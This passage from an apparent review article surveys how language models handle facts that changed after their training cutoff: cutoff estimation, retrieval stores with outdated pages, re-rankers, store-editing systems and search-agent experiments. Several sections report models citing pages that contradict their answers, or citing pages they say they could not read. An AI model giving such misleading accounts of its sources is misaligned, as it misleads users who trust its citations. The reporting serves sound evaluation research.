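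| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 10.8% |

Astra's chance-corrected accuracy was about 38% when it had to answer every question, but it answered only 3.6% of the questions when it could decline. A tester who saw only the second run would conclude that Astra knew almost nothing about 2026. So a low closed-book score doesn't show that the facts are unseen if the model could decline to answer.

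### Which version of a page a model knows best

*Dated Data*, the 2024 paper that introduced the term *effective cutoff*, describes a way to estimate when a model's knowledge ends without asking it questions. The method uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's perplexity on a text is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token one quarter.

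Researchers at Johns Hopkins University took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version and averaged the results by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff, meaning the model predicts that month's version of Wikipedia best.

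Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity for that month. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that training text were versions from before 2023. New releases of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, contain many old pages, and the deduplication filters missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing.

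This explanation should still hold for any model trained on years of web text, and it helps explain why old values of changed facts persist. But an effective cutoff is the wrong date for deciding what a model has never seen. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was 2019, but its training text also included Wikipedia pages from 2023. The method also works only on models that expose their token probabilities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the published code to apply it to five more models.

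The broader claim that knowledge ends earlier than developers state has mixed support in newer work. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models only a date and asked 20 times how the market had moved, then took the last month in which they still tended to recall an outcome. Of the seven models with official dates, five had a measured month three to eight months before the official one, one matched it, and one was a month later. The measured month for Haiku 4.5 was October 2024, four months before the FinCutBench date. The two tests define the end of knowledge differently and cover different things, so the gap does not mean that either date is wrong.

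### Why the edge is blurred

Training data contains less text about the last months it covers, because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards. Anthropic, for example, dates Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge to January 2025, six months before its training data ends. A model's knowledge can also decline in steps. *LLMLagBench*, which uses 1,713 dated news questions and scores each answer from 0 to 2, found that Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The paper suggests that the steps correspond to separate phases of training.

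Developers also train a finished model further on newer material, such as users' ratings of its answers. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data, more than three months after Astra's stated cutoff. The hidden instructions that a chat product gives its model can also include news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

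A model that gives a correct fact from after its cutoff may have guessed it. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. The press had discussed a possible visit in October, so the researchers can't tell whether the model recalled the date or inferred it.

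Company earnings raise a similar doubt. Li and colleagues gave Sol a company and a quarter and asked for earnings per share, accepting answers within five cents or 10%. For results published after its Boundary, Sol was right 31.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for an older Qwen model. But when Sol had to forecast the same figures from the previous four quarters, it was right 32.3% of the time. So most of its apparent recall could be estimates based on earlier results.

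Many developers publish no cutoff, and a model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, while LLMLagBench lists the developer's date as July 2024 and measured the cutoff as September 2023. Published dates can also disagree. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's support page gives August 2025 as the end of the training data, but Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that month as the end of *reliable* knowledge and January 2026 as the end of the training data.

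Researchers also copy mistaken cutoffs into their papers. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists a cutoff of early 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's support page gives January 2026. The paper's test questions start in September 2026, about seven months after the cutoff, not the 20 that the paper's date implies.

### Rules for building a test

**Test facts should have become public after the model's release.** Paleka and colleagues point out that the release date is a firm upper limit on what a model knows, provided that nobody updates the weights or hidden instructions afterwards. For the 2026 models in the table with stated cutoffs, this rules out only the four to six months after the cutoff. If that leaves too few facts, the test can instead start six months after the stated cutoff, a gap that would have covered every leak described above. Each fact should be dated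 by when the news first appeared, not when the change took effect.

**Each model should have its own cutoff date.** A single date for all models, like the one Walters and colleagues used, is safe but discards facts that older models couldn't have seen. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, drops a question only for models whose cutoff falls after the question opened. A fixed window that ignores these differences can mislead badly. Jia found that one model could work out the month behind an undated set of economic figures in 69% of supposedly post-cutoff cases, but nine of the window's 17 months were within the model's measured memory. In the months after that, the rate was 38%.

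A closed-book test requires web search to be off, and Jia notes that some 2026 models search by default. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't help. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model can avoid mentioning those events while its forecasts still benefit from knowing them.

A cutoff test should also include facts that did not change, drawn from the same source, with similar wording and similarly famous subjects. If closed-book accuracy is low on the new facts but not on the unchanged ones, as in EvoWiki, the date is a likely reason. If it is low on both, the problem may be the prompt or the scoring. It also helps to test a model several years older on the new questions, because it can't have seen the answers and anything it scores above chance comes from educated guesses.

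**A test should include a closed-book run for every model.** On multiple-choice questions, this run should require the model to choose an answer, and a second run can allow it to decline. *MedKIT* (2026), a test of updating models with new medical evidence, reports a closed-book baseline and gives all its results as gains over it. Its five models scored 35% to 41% on three-way questions, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On open questions marked by another model, they scored 67% and 47%. The paper attributes these scores to partial credit for answers that only resembled the right one.

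## When the store holds both the old and the new version of a fact

Even when careful dating ensures that a model has never seen the new version of a fact, the text store may not supply it. Most stores add new pages without removing old ones, so the page announcing Enrique Lores as PayPal's chief executive joins older pages about Alex Chriss. In EvoWiki, old values mentioned inside current pages were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B give more outdated answers. When whole outdated pages remain, the retriever may fetch only the old page, or the model may get both and follow the old one. Removing or marking the old page could prevent either error.

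### Two versions of each fact

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and built 96,124 questions. Each question has a current and an outdated answer, with the source sentence for each answer.

For each article, a program splits the old and new versions into sentences and uses a diff algorithm to find the sentences that changed. Simple rules then discard edits that almost certainly don't change the facts, such as corrected spellings, a pronoun replaced by a name, or "USA" replaced by "United States". They also discard sentences that only gained or only lost words. This reduced 3.7 million edited sentence pairs to 943,000.

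A second diff strikes through deleted tokens and underlines added ones, and a small language model judges whether the edit changes a fact. The researchers trained this model on about 2,000 pairs that three people had labelled, and it was right on 96.8% of the pairs held back for testing. Treating every edit as a change of fact would have been right only 21% of the time. This step left 134,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a question for each pair, with two short, contradictory answers, and checked the results.

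One question asks who currently holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer was Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. Other questions are ones nobody would ask. For example, the Jamaican football team's list of caps and goals is correct as of a match against a particular opponent, and one question asks who that opponent was. The answer changed from Canada to Dominica to Venezuela.

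### The search finds both versions

Ouyang and colleagues put the current and earlier versions of all the articles into one BM25 search engine. Its top five results included a page with the current answer for 87.1% of questions and a page with an outdated answer for 88.4%. A sentence naming Lord de Mauley matches the question as well as one naming Lord Ashton.

Vector retrievers have the same difficulty. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026), a draft by the developer of a commercial memory product, measured the vector similarity of related statements. Statements that contradicted the original averaged 0.81, and restatements of it averaged 0.80. The test had only 54 such pairs, but contradictions score this high because changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters the text less than rewording the whole sentence does.

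The obvious remedy is to lower the score of older pages. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%. A fact can stay true long after its page was last edited. The page naming Lord Ashton is dated 1 July 2024, so it looks four months old in a test that takes 1 November as the current date. Stronger date weighting pushed more current passages out of the top five. TempRALM, a published method that combines relevance with recency, cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55.1% to 24.0%, and the share with a current passage from 73.1% to 47.3%.

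Many systems add a *re-ranker*, a second model that reorders the retriever's results. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on sets of passages that contained, for each question, one correct passage from the current version of a Wikipedia page and 50 wrong ones. Some of the wrong passages came from older versions of the page, and others from the current version but without the answer. Between 85% and 98% of the passages that the re-rankers placed above the correct one were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with, but every passage included its date, so the re-rankers' input was enough to distinguish old passages from current ones.

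An and colleagues also measured how a preference for recent text affects rankings when the facts don't change. They used average precision, which for a question with one right passage is 100 divided by that passage's rank. TempRALM scored 77.8 on changing facts and 40.3 on unchanging ones, while an ordinary re-ranker scored 62.4 and 60.9. Rewording the ordinary re-ranker's instructions worked better, with one version scoring 77.7 and 61.0. A re-ranker that takes instructions can therefore adjust for whether recency matters, which a fixed penalty for age can't do.

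### One outdated passage beside the right one

To test the reader separately, Ouyang and colleagues always supplied the passage with the current answer. In one condition they added an unhelpful passage on a similar subject, and in the other they added the outdated version. They put the date on every passage, gave the models the current date, and told them to answer "Unsure" if they didn't know. Any answer that is neither correct nor "Unsure" counts as wrong here.

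| Reader | Correct, with unhelpful passage | Wrong, with unhelpful passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 4.1% | 83.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 4.6% | 68.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 3.5% | 55.6% | 21.7% |

Adding the outdated passage lowered the reader models' accuracy by 10 to 24 points and at least doubled their wrong answers. Extra text alone can't explain this, because going from one unhelpful passage to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than a point. The scoring doesn't separate stale answers from other errors, but the outdated passage was the only difference between the conditions.

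The order of the two passages also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B got 90.1% right with the newer passage first and 75.1% with the older one first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the older passage first, getting 70.0% right compared with 42.1% with the newer one first. A model that compared the dates would choose the same passage in either order, so these models were relying partly on position. Because they preferred different positions, sorting the passages by date helps one model and harms the other.

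If the retriever returns only the outdated version, the model has nothing to compare it with. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B answered these questions wrongly 83.1% of the time. With no retrieved text, it was wrong 28.6% of the time and answered that it was unsure 62.0% of the time.

The mixed store was still useful. With the full system, Llama 3.1 70B answered 64.8% of questions correctly, compared with 9.4% closed-book, and its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 13.2%. The retriever did not supply the current passage for about 27% of questions, so missing passages probably account for most of this model's failures. The smaller readers lost more accuracy by misusing the passages they received.

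All the outdated passages in this test are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge is unlike the web. Because the versions are worded almost identically, the date is almost the only clue to which one is current. An old news story about Alex Chriss would differ from a new one about Enrique Lores in many other ways, some of which would help the model and some of which would mislead it.

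### Ranking facts by the date in the question

Penalising old pages makes sense only for questions about the present. A question about March 2024 needs a fact that held in March 2024, even if newer ones exist. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues used to compare fine-tuning with retrieval has many such questions. They stored each fact as a triple with a date added, such as (World's Richest Person, held by, Jeff Bezos, 2024-03-05), and asked three kinds of question:

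- **One date:** who was the richest person on 20 August 2025? (Elon Musk)
- **Several dates:** who held the title at any point in 2024? (Musk, Bernard Arnault and Bezos)
- **Several sources:** which company's share surge cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025? (Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison overtook him)

Their own method, Chronos, first has the model work out which period the question is about. It then scores each fact by

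score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ / τ)

Here Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and that period, or zero if the date falls inside it. The last term is 1 when Δ is zero and shrinks as Δ grows, reaching 0.37 at τ days. Liu and colleagues set τ to 180 days and α to 0.75, so similarity makes up three quarters of the score's weight.

One example question is "Who was the world's richest person on 20 March 2024?" The dates below come from the benchmark, but the similarities are invented.

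| Fact | Similarity | Δ in days | exp(−Δ / 180) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, from 11 September 2025 | 0.85 | 540 | 0.05 | 0.650 |
| Bezos, from 5 March 2024 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.830 |
| Arnault, from 2 April 2024 | 0.80 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.833 |

By similarity alone, the retriever would rank Musk first, with a fact from 18 months too late. The date term moves him to the bottom. But it also puts Arnault just above Bezos, although Arnault took the title 13 days after the date in question. This happens because the formula measures how close two dates are, not whether the fact was true yet. Chronos passes on the four best facts from each search, so the reader still receives the fact about Bezos, but has to work out from the dates who held the title on 20 March.

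Chronos helps with that step by arranging the facts, along with any the model recalls from memory, as one overall timeline and as a separate timeline for each person, company or title. It can also run one more search if something seems to be missing. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One date | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
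| Llama 3.1 8B, best of three editing methods | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated retrieval | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chronos | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 86.7 | 50.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o, repeated retrieval | 93.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o, Chronos | 96.3 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

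With the editing methods, each edit tended to overwrite the previous one. Liu and colleagues asked who was richest on five dates between January and June 2024. With WISE, the best of the three methods, the model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates and was right for two. The other two methods made the model worse at single-date questions than it was without editing.

Plain retrieval keeps every version of a fact, but it can fail to select the ones a question needs. It returns four facts, while the benchmark has seven about the richest person, all worded almost identically. Only one mentions Bezos. If the retriever picked four of the seven at random, it would miss that one three times in seven, and the list of names for 2024 would be incomplete even if the model used the retrieved facts correctly.

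Liu and colleagues also removed parts of Chronos one at a time, using GPT-4o. Without the date term, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on questions about a single date, 8.7 on questions about several dates and 11.9 on questions about several sources. Without the separate timelines, it fell by 6.4, 17.0 and 20.3 points. So arranging the facts for the reader mattered more than ranking them for the retriever. Only 59 questions involved several sources, so the drops of 11.9 and 20.3 points amount to seven and 12 questions. The experiment has no gold-passage condition, so it doesn't measure how much the reader would still get wrong with exactly the right facts.

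It also doesn't show how hard a real store is to maintain, because the researchers had already reduced theirs to 513 short statements, each with the correct date, and getting to that point is most of the work.

### Correcting the store when a document arrives

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ERASE, a system that does part of this work automatically. ERASE stores short factual sentences, each with the dates on which it was known to be true or false.

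Suppose the store holds "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and a new document reports that UPS has fired Mary. ERASE first retrieves the entries most similar to the document. A language model then labels each entry as supported by the document, unaffected by it or made false by it. The model tries to rewrite each false entry using the document and the entries that are still true, which here would give "Bob works at UPS". If it can't, ERASE keeps the entry and adds the date on which it became false. Finally, the model extracts any new facts from the document and adds them to the store. Questions then go through ordinary retrieval, and the reader model receives each fact with its history.

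One test used 1,149 news articles about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024, such as footballers' clubs and government posts. The questions were multiple choice, with every answer that had been true at any time as an option. Li and colleagues (2024 version) report that after the system had read every article, Mixtral 8x7B was 13 points more accurate with ERASE than when the articles were simply added to the store, and Llama 3 8B was about 6 points more accurate. Llama 3 8B has a cutoff of March 2023, so it may have seen many of these changes in training.

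The second test avoids that problem because its facts come from invented conversations between invented people. In this table, "passages" means storing the conversations as they are, and "separate facts" means splitting them into sentences as ERASE does, but without correcting old entries.

| Reader and store | Fact never changed | Changed once | Changed twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, passages | 86.0% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
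| Mixtral, separate facts | 82.7% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Mixtral, ERASE | 82.0% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, passages | 84.4% | 57.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, separate facts | 82.6% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ERASE | 82.0% | 65.3% | 65.2% |

For facts that changed at least twice, ERASE scored 7.0 points higher than plain addition with Mixtral and 10.0 points higher with Llama. The corrections account for 5.2 of Mixtral's 7.0 points. For Llama, 6.8 of the 10.0 points came from splitting the text into separate facts and only 3.2 from the corrections, which is about one standard error. Splitting also made both models do worse on facts that had never changed, probably because some details get lost or distorted in the rewriting.

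Mixtral did much better when it received the entire conversation, scoring 75.7% on the facts that changed most often. The conversations averaged about 11,000 tokens and fit in a single prompt. The news collection didn't fit, and ERASE did better on it than filling the prompt with articles.

#### Changes that no document states

ERASE's corrections did not help when a change had unstated consequences. In one conversation, Katie mentions her new job as a library assistant. Her salary, hours and colleagues should change too, but the retriever found none of those entries, so the store still listed her old salary of $100,000. In another case, the retriever found the entry on Olivia's working hours, but the model did not change it because nothing in the conversation contradicted it. On questions about unstated consequences where the facts had changed at least twice, Mixtral scored 27.2% with ERASE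 and 30.2% with a store of separate facts that were never corrected.

Updating the store with a language model requires a retriever to find the affected entries and a reader to judge them, the same two components used to answer questions. In a sample of ERASE's errors on the news questions, Li and colleagues found that the most common cause was a failure to find the entries that needed changing (40%), followed by faulty reasoning at answer time (35%). Some errors had more than one cause.

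Correcting the store also takes many tokens. Adding a chunk of conversation used about 42,000 tokens and answering a question about 1,700, so one addition used as many as about 25 questions. That is worthwhile if people consult the store far more often than they add to it. An uncorrected mistake could also spread through later edits, and Li and colleagues warn that this could get worse in stores with hundreds of thousands of documents.

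### Recording when a fact stopped being true

Deleting the old version would be simpler, but it makes questions about the past unanswerable. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a test of several stores on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts at particular times. A store with only the latest version of each page gave conflicting answers 0.1% of the time, but the retriever found none of the facts the questions needed. ERASE's histories help with questions about the past. After the store had been updated with all the news, Mixtral with ERASE still answered 64.8% of the questions about the start of the period, compared with 58.2% when the articles were simply added to the store.

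A publication date is a poor substitute for such a history. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 50 official recommendations and rules that a later source had replaced on a known date. They gave models the old text and a question dated either before or after the replacement. When the models had only the dates of the text and the question, their answers barely changed with the question's date. When they were also told when the old text had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Models with seven or eight billion parameters improved much less.

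With the end date supplied, the task mostly requires comparing two dates, so the larger models' success isn't surprising. Their failure without it also makes sense, because a text's date doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. This also limits date-based ranking. Ahmed and colleagues found that, when dates were accurate, a re-ranker combining relevance with recency lowered the share of correct closed-book answers that outdated documents spoiled. The reduction was 4.6 to 10.0 points. With wrong dates, the re-ranker could favour the outdated document.

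Wikidata gives end dates for many positions and club memberships, but a news article is written before its facts go out of date. Somebody has to add the end date later, or a system like ERASE has to infer it from a document that contradicts the old entry.

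## When the right page is found and the old answer is still given

Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". Luna searched PayPal's site once, with Chriss's name in the query, and opened none of the 18 results. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited an outdated article on the site, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss as CEO five months earlier.

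The fact in this example may not be strictly unseen. PayPal (2026) announced Lores's appointment on 3 February, before Luna's stated cutoff of 16 February, so the announcement could be in Luna's training text. The study excluded only changes announced before 1 February, so it included this one.

When Gopher did poorly on questions about events after 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues suspected in 2022 that old knowledge was overriding new evidence, but they couldn't tell whether the right page was missing or the model had ignored it. The Imperial College study can distinguish these cases because every model in its main experiment could reach a page with the current answer.

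### The same ten search results for every model

The 225 changed facts come from six domains:

| Domain | Facts | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| US drug labels | 62 | A new clause in a revised label |
| Company finance | 52 | Quarterly revenue, a ticker symbol or a stock listing |
| Sport | 47 | An athlete's club |
| People | 43 | A death |
| Company officers | 13 | A senior post at a large US company |
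| Chemicals | 8 | A cancer-risk classification |

A program extracted the facts from sources such as regulatory filings and Wikipedia. The study also used 120 control facts that had not changed. The control footballers, for example, had been at the same club since March 2024 or earlier, and the researchers matched them to the transferred players by league, time at the club and fame. Errors on the controls show how often a model is wrong about facts that have not changed.

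The models got several kinds of prompt about each fact. Open questions asked, for example, which club Bernardo Silva plays for (Real Madrid, formerly Manchester City). Claim checks gave either the old or the current value and asked whether it was accurate. Fact sheets contained one outdated line among true ones. Most prompts allowed the model to say it could not verify the answer.

With live web search, each model writes its own queries and the results change from day to day, so a stale answer could come from a poor query, a poor ranking or misreading the results. Walters and colleagues therefore saved ten Brave Search results for each fact, and gave every model those same results whatever its query. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (the short extract shown under each link). The researchers inserted the page with the correct answer if it was missing, as it was for 62 of the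 223 facts with saved results.

Differences between models then come from how they use the results. However, the experiment can't measure how well a model searches, and the right page is easier to reach than it would be on the open web. The researchers also ran Luna with OpenAI's own live search for comparison.

### Answers and refusals

The tests covered Luna and six open-weight configurations (models whose weights anyone can download). Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly. With the saved results, the seven configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4%.

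These percentages exclude refusals: accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct, stale and otherwise wrong answers. Luna declined most of the questions without search, and the models declined some even with search, so the table also gives correct answers as a share of all 223 facts, assuming that each model was asked about every one.

| Configuration | Correct answers / answers given | Accuracy | Share of all 223 facts | Searches with no page opened |
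|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 201 / 213 | 94.4% | 90% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 179 / 195 | 91.8% | 80% | 9.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 165 / 173 | 95.4% | 74% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 163 / 182 | 89.6% | 73% | 56.5% |
| gemma-4-31b | 160 / 174 | 92.0% | 72% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 159 / 172 | 92.4% | 71% | 2.6% |
| qwen3-8b | 133 / 155 | 85.8% | 60% | 76.0% |

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, answered 40 fewer questions than GLM-5.3-Flash and got 36 fewer right, so a user who wants an answer to every question would be better off with GLM.

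Search also improved the models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. Without it, they judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate".

### Answering from the snippets

The last column of the table gives the share of searches, across all kinds of prompt, in which the model answered from the snippets alone. It ranges from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna's share was 9.9% with the saved results but 53.6% with OpenAI's live search, so how often a model answers from snippets alone can depend heavily on its search tool. The study doesn't establish which feature of the tool makes the difference.

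Answers based on snippets were stale 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366). When the model opened a page and cited it, 1.3% of its answers were stale (8 of 632). When it opened a page without citing it, 1.7% were.

This gap doesn't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers, because the figures pool all seven configurations, and the one that skipped pages most often, qwen3-8b, was also the least accurate. Sports questions affect the gap even more. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of the sports answers based on snippets were stale (53 of 262), compared with 1 of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened. Those 53 make up most of the 87 stale answers, and without them the rate falls to about 3%.

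The snippets help to explain why sports facts are so hard. At least one snippet gave the player's current club for 72% of these facts, and at least one gave the former club for 70%, so a model that reads only the snippets often has to choose between two clubs. The first line of the player's Wikipedia page would usually show which is current. For drug labels, only 8% of the facts had the new clause in any snippet and none had the old one, so models could rarely answer without opening a page, but the snippets didn't point them to an outdated answer.

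Some prompts were also difficult whichever search tool the model used. On prompts where Luna had given a stale answer with live search, the seven configurations using saved results gave stale answers 12.9% of the time, against 5.0% on prompts where Luna had not made that error. As a check on the method, the researchers made the same comparison for an error they didn't expect to recur, and found no link.

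### Citations that contradict the answer

In the study, a citation is unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value in the answer, so an old page that supports an old answer doesn't count. With the saved results, 1.0% of Luna's graded answers and 9.4% of qwen3-8b's had unfaithful citations. On the control facts, the rates were 0% and 4.0%. A person confirmed every unfaithful citation, which matters because a few grading errors could shift the smaller rates.

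Unfaithful citations come mostly with stale answers. When a model answered an open question with the old value and cited a source, 27 of 33 citations were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 when it gave the current value. So a model that gives the old value often links to a page with the new one, and a user who clicks the link would find the mistake.

A model can open a page and still miss outdated information. When researchers asked gpt-oss-120b for sources for fact sheets that each contained one outdated line, it almost always opened a page but left the outdated line unflagged in 29 of 44 cases.

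Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report far more misleading citations in *Verified Misguidance*. They had ten models with web search answer 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations misrepresented the cited page. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. It measures something different from the rate in Walters and colleagues, who required a contradiction on one particular value. *Verified Misguidance* also counts statements that don't appear on the page, and it covers long expert answers instead of short facts.

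A citation may not show that the model read the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that xAI's service cited the test page in nearly every answer, but in 46% of its answers said it couldn't read the page. OpenAI's service also cited pages that it said it couldn't read. The paper also reports that Anthropic's service answered from old copies of real pages. In a live search, a stale answer can therefore come from a stale copy even when the model reads that copy correctly. Saved results rule this out because every model opens the same stored text.

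### Putting the page in the prompt

To find out how many errors come from models not opening the page, the researchers took 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked models to check a claim naming the former club. They gave the models either no evidence, the saved search results, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model called the outdated claim accurate.

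| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

With the page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b made no mistakes. In all 14 of its failures with the search results, it hadn't opened a page, so its problem was finding the evidence rather than reading it. The errors of gpt-oss-20b also nearly disappeared. But qwen3-8b still endorsed the former club in 8 of 49 cases, and in 12 of 49 when the prompt also asked for sources.

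Without any evidence (first row), qwen3-8b endorsed the former club only once, but it is unlikely to have known about the transfers. Every claim in this experiment was outdated, so a model that rejects or declines every claim gets a perfect score, and qwen3-8b may have been reluctant to accept claims it couldn't check. With the page, it accepted more of them, possibly because a footballer's Wikipedia page also mentions former clubs and the model treated such a mention as support. Llama 3.1 8B probably made a similar mistake in EvoWiki, where retrieval led to more answers with old values.

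The position of the question in the prompt may matter too. In a search agent's context, the question comes first, followed by thousands of words of search results. The researchers reran 157 fact-sheet checks that models had failed, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. The models then passed 41 of them (26%). The researchers didn't rerun the same checks without the repeated prompt, so some of the 41 might have passed anyway. Only one of gemma-4-31b's 22 failures became a pass, which is unsurprising because that model seldom opens pages and so would seldom have received the repeated prompt.

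### The same conflict in earlier experiments

Researchers have studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and the text it is given since at least 2021, mostly by putting a false answer into a passage. These older results show how much models have changed.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that a model could already answer questions from and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When they asked T5 whom the United States fought, it still answered "Germany". T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, and up to 75% of the time after fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

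They measured this tendency with a memorisation ratio:

ratio = original answers / (original answers + replaced answers)

The ratio was 27.1% for questions whose answers also appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% for questions with new answers, so most of what overrode the passage came from fine-tuning on similar questions. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training on passages with replaced answers brought the 27.1% down to 1.9%, so a reader can learn to follow the text. These results don't settle whether it should do so when the answer in the text is Taiwan.

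By 2024, models followed correct text much more reliably. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. When only the supplied passage was right, the models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. Trusting the text too much had become the bigger problem, since the models adopted a wrong passage 31% to 63% of the time when only their own answer was right. But with four related passages added, Claude Opus followed the correct one 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

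Swapping names into passages also makes the conflict artificial. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) instead tests models on unedited passages that contradict their closed-book answers. According to the summary in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), models corrected themselves more often than the artificial tests had suggested, but they were more likely to repeat their old answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. A current page about a changed fact often mentions the old answer as well.

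#### Models of 2026

In the simplest case, models now rarely keep their old answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to about 71% on the most popular subjects. Resisting a false sentence is not a mistake, but a model that has already named Alex Chriss may resist a true correction in the same way.

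Stored knowledge influences larger models too. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the supplied passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge in an implausible way than if the passage agreed with it. One of the implausible passages attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. A new chief executive is far more believable, so this gap overstates the problem for most changed facts. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to update facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the supplied text better than how well known the fact was.

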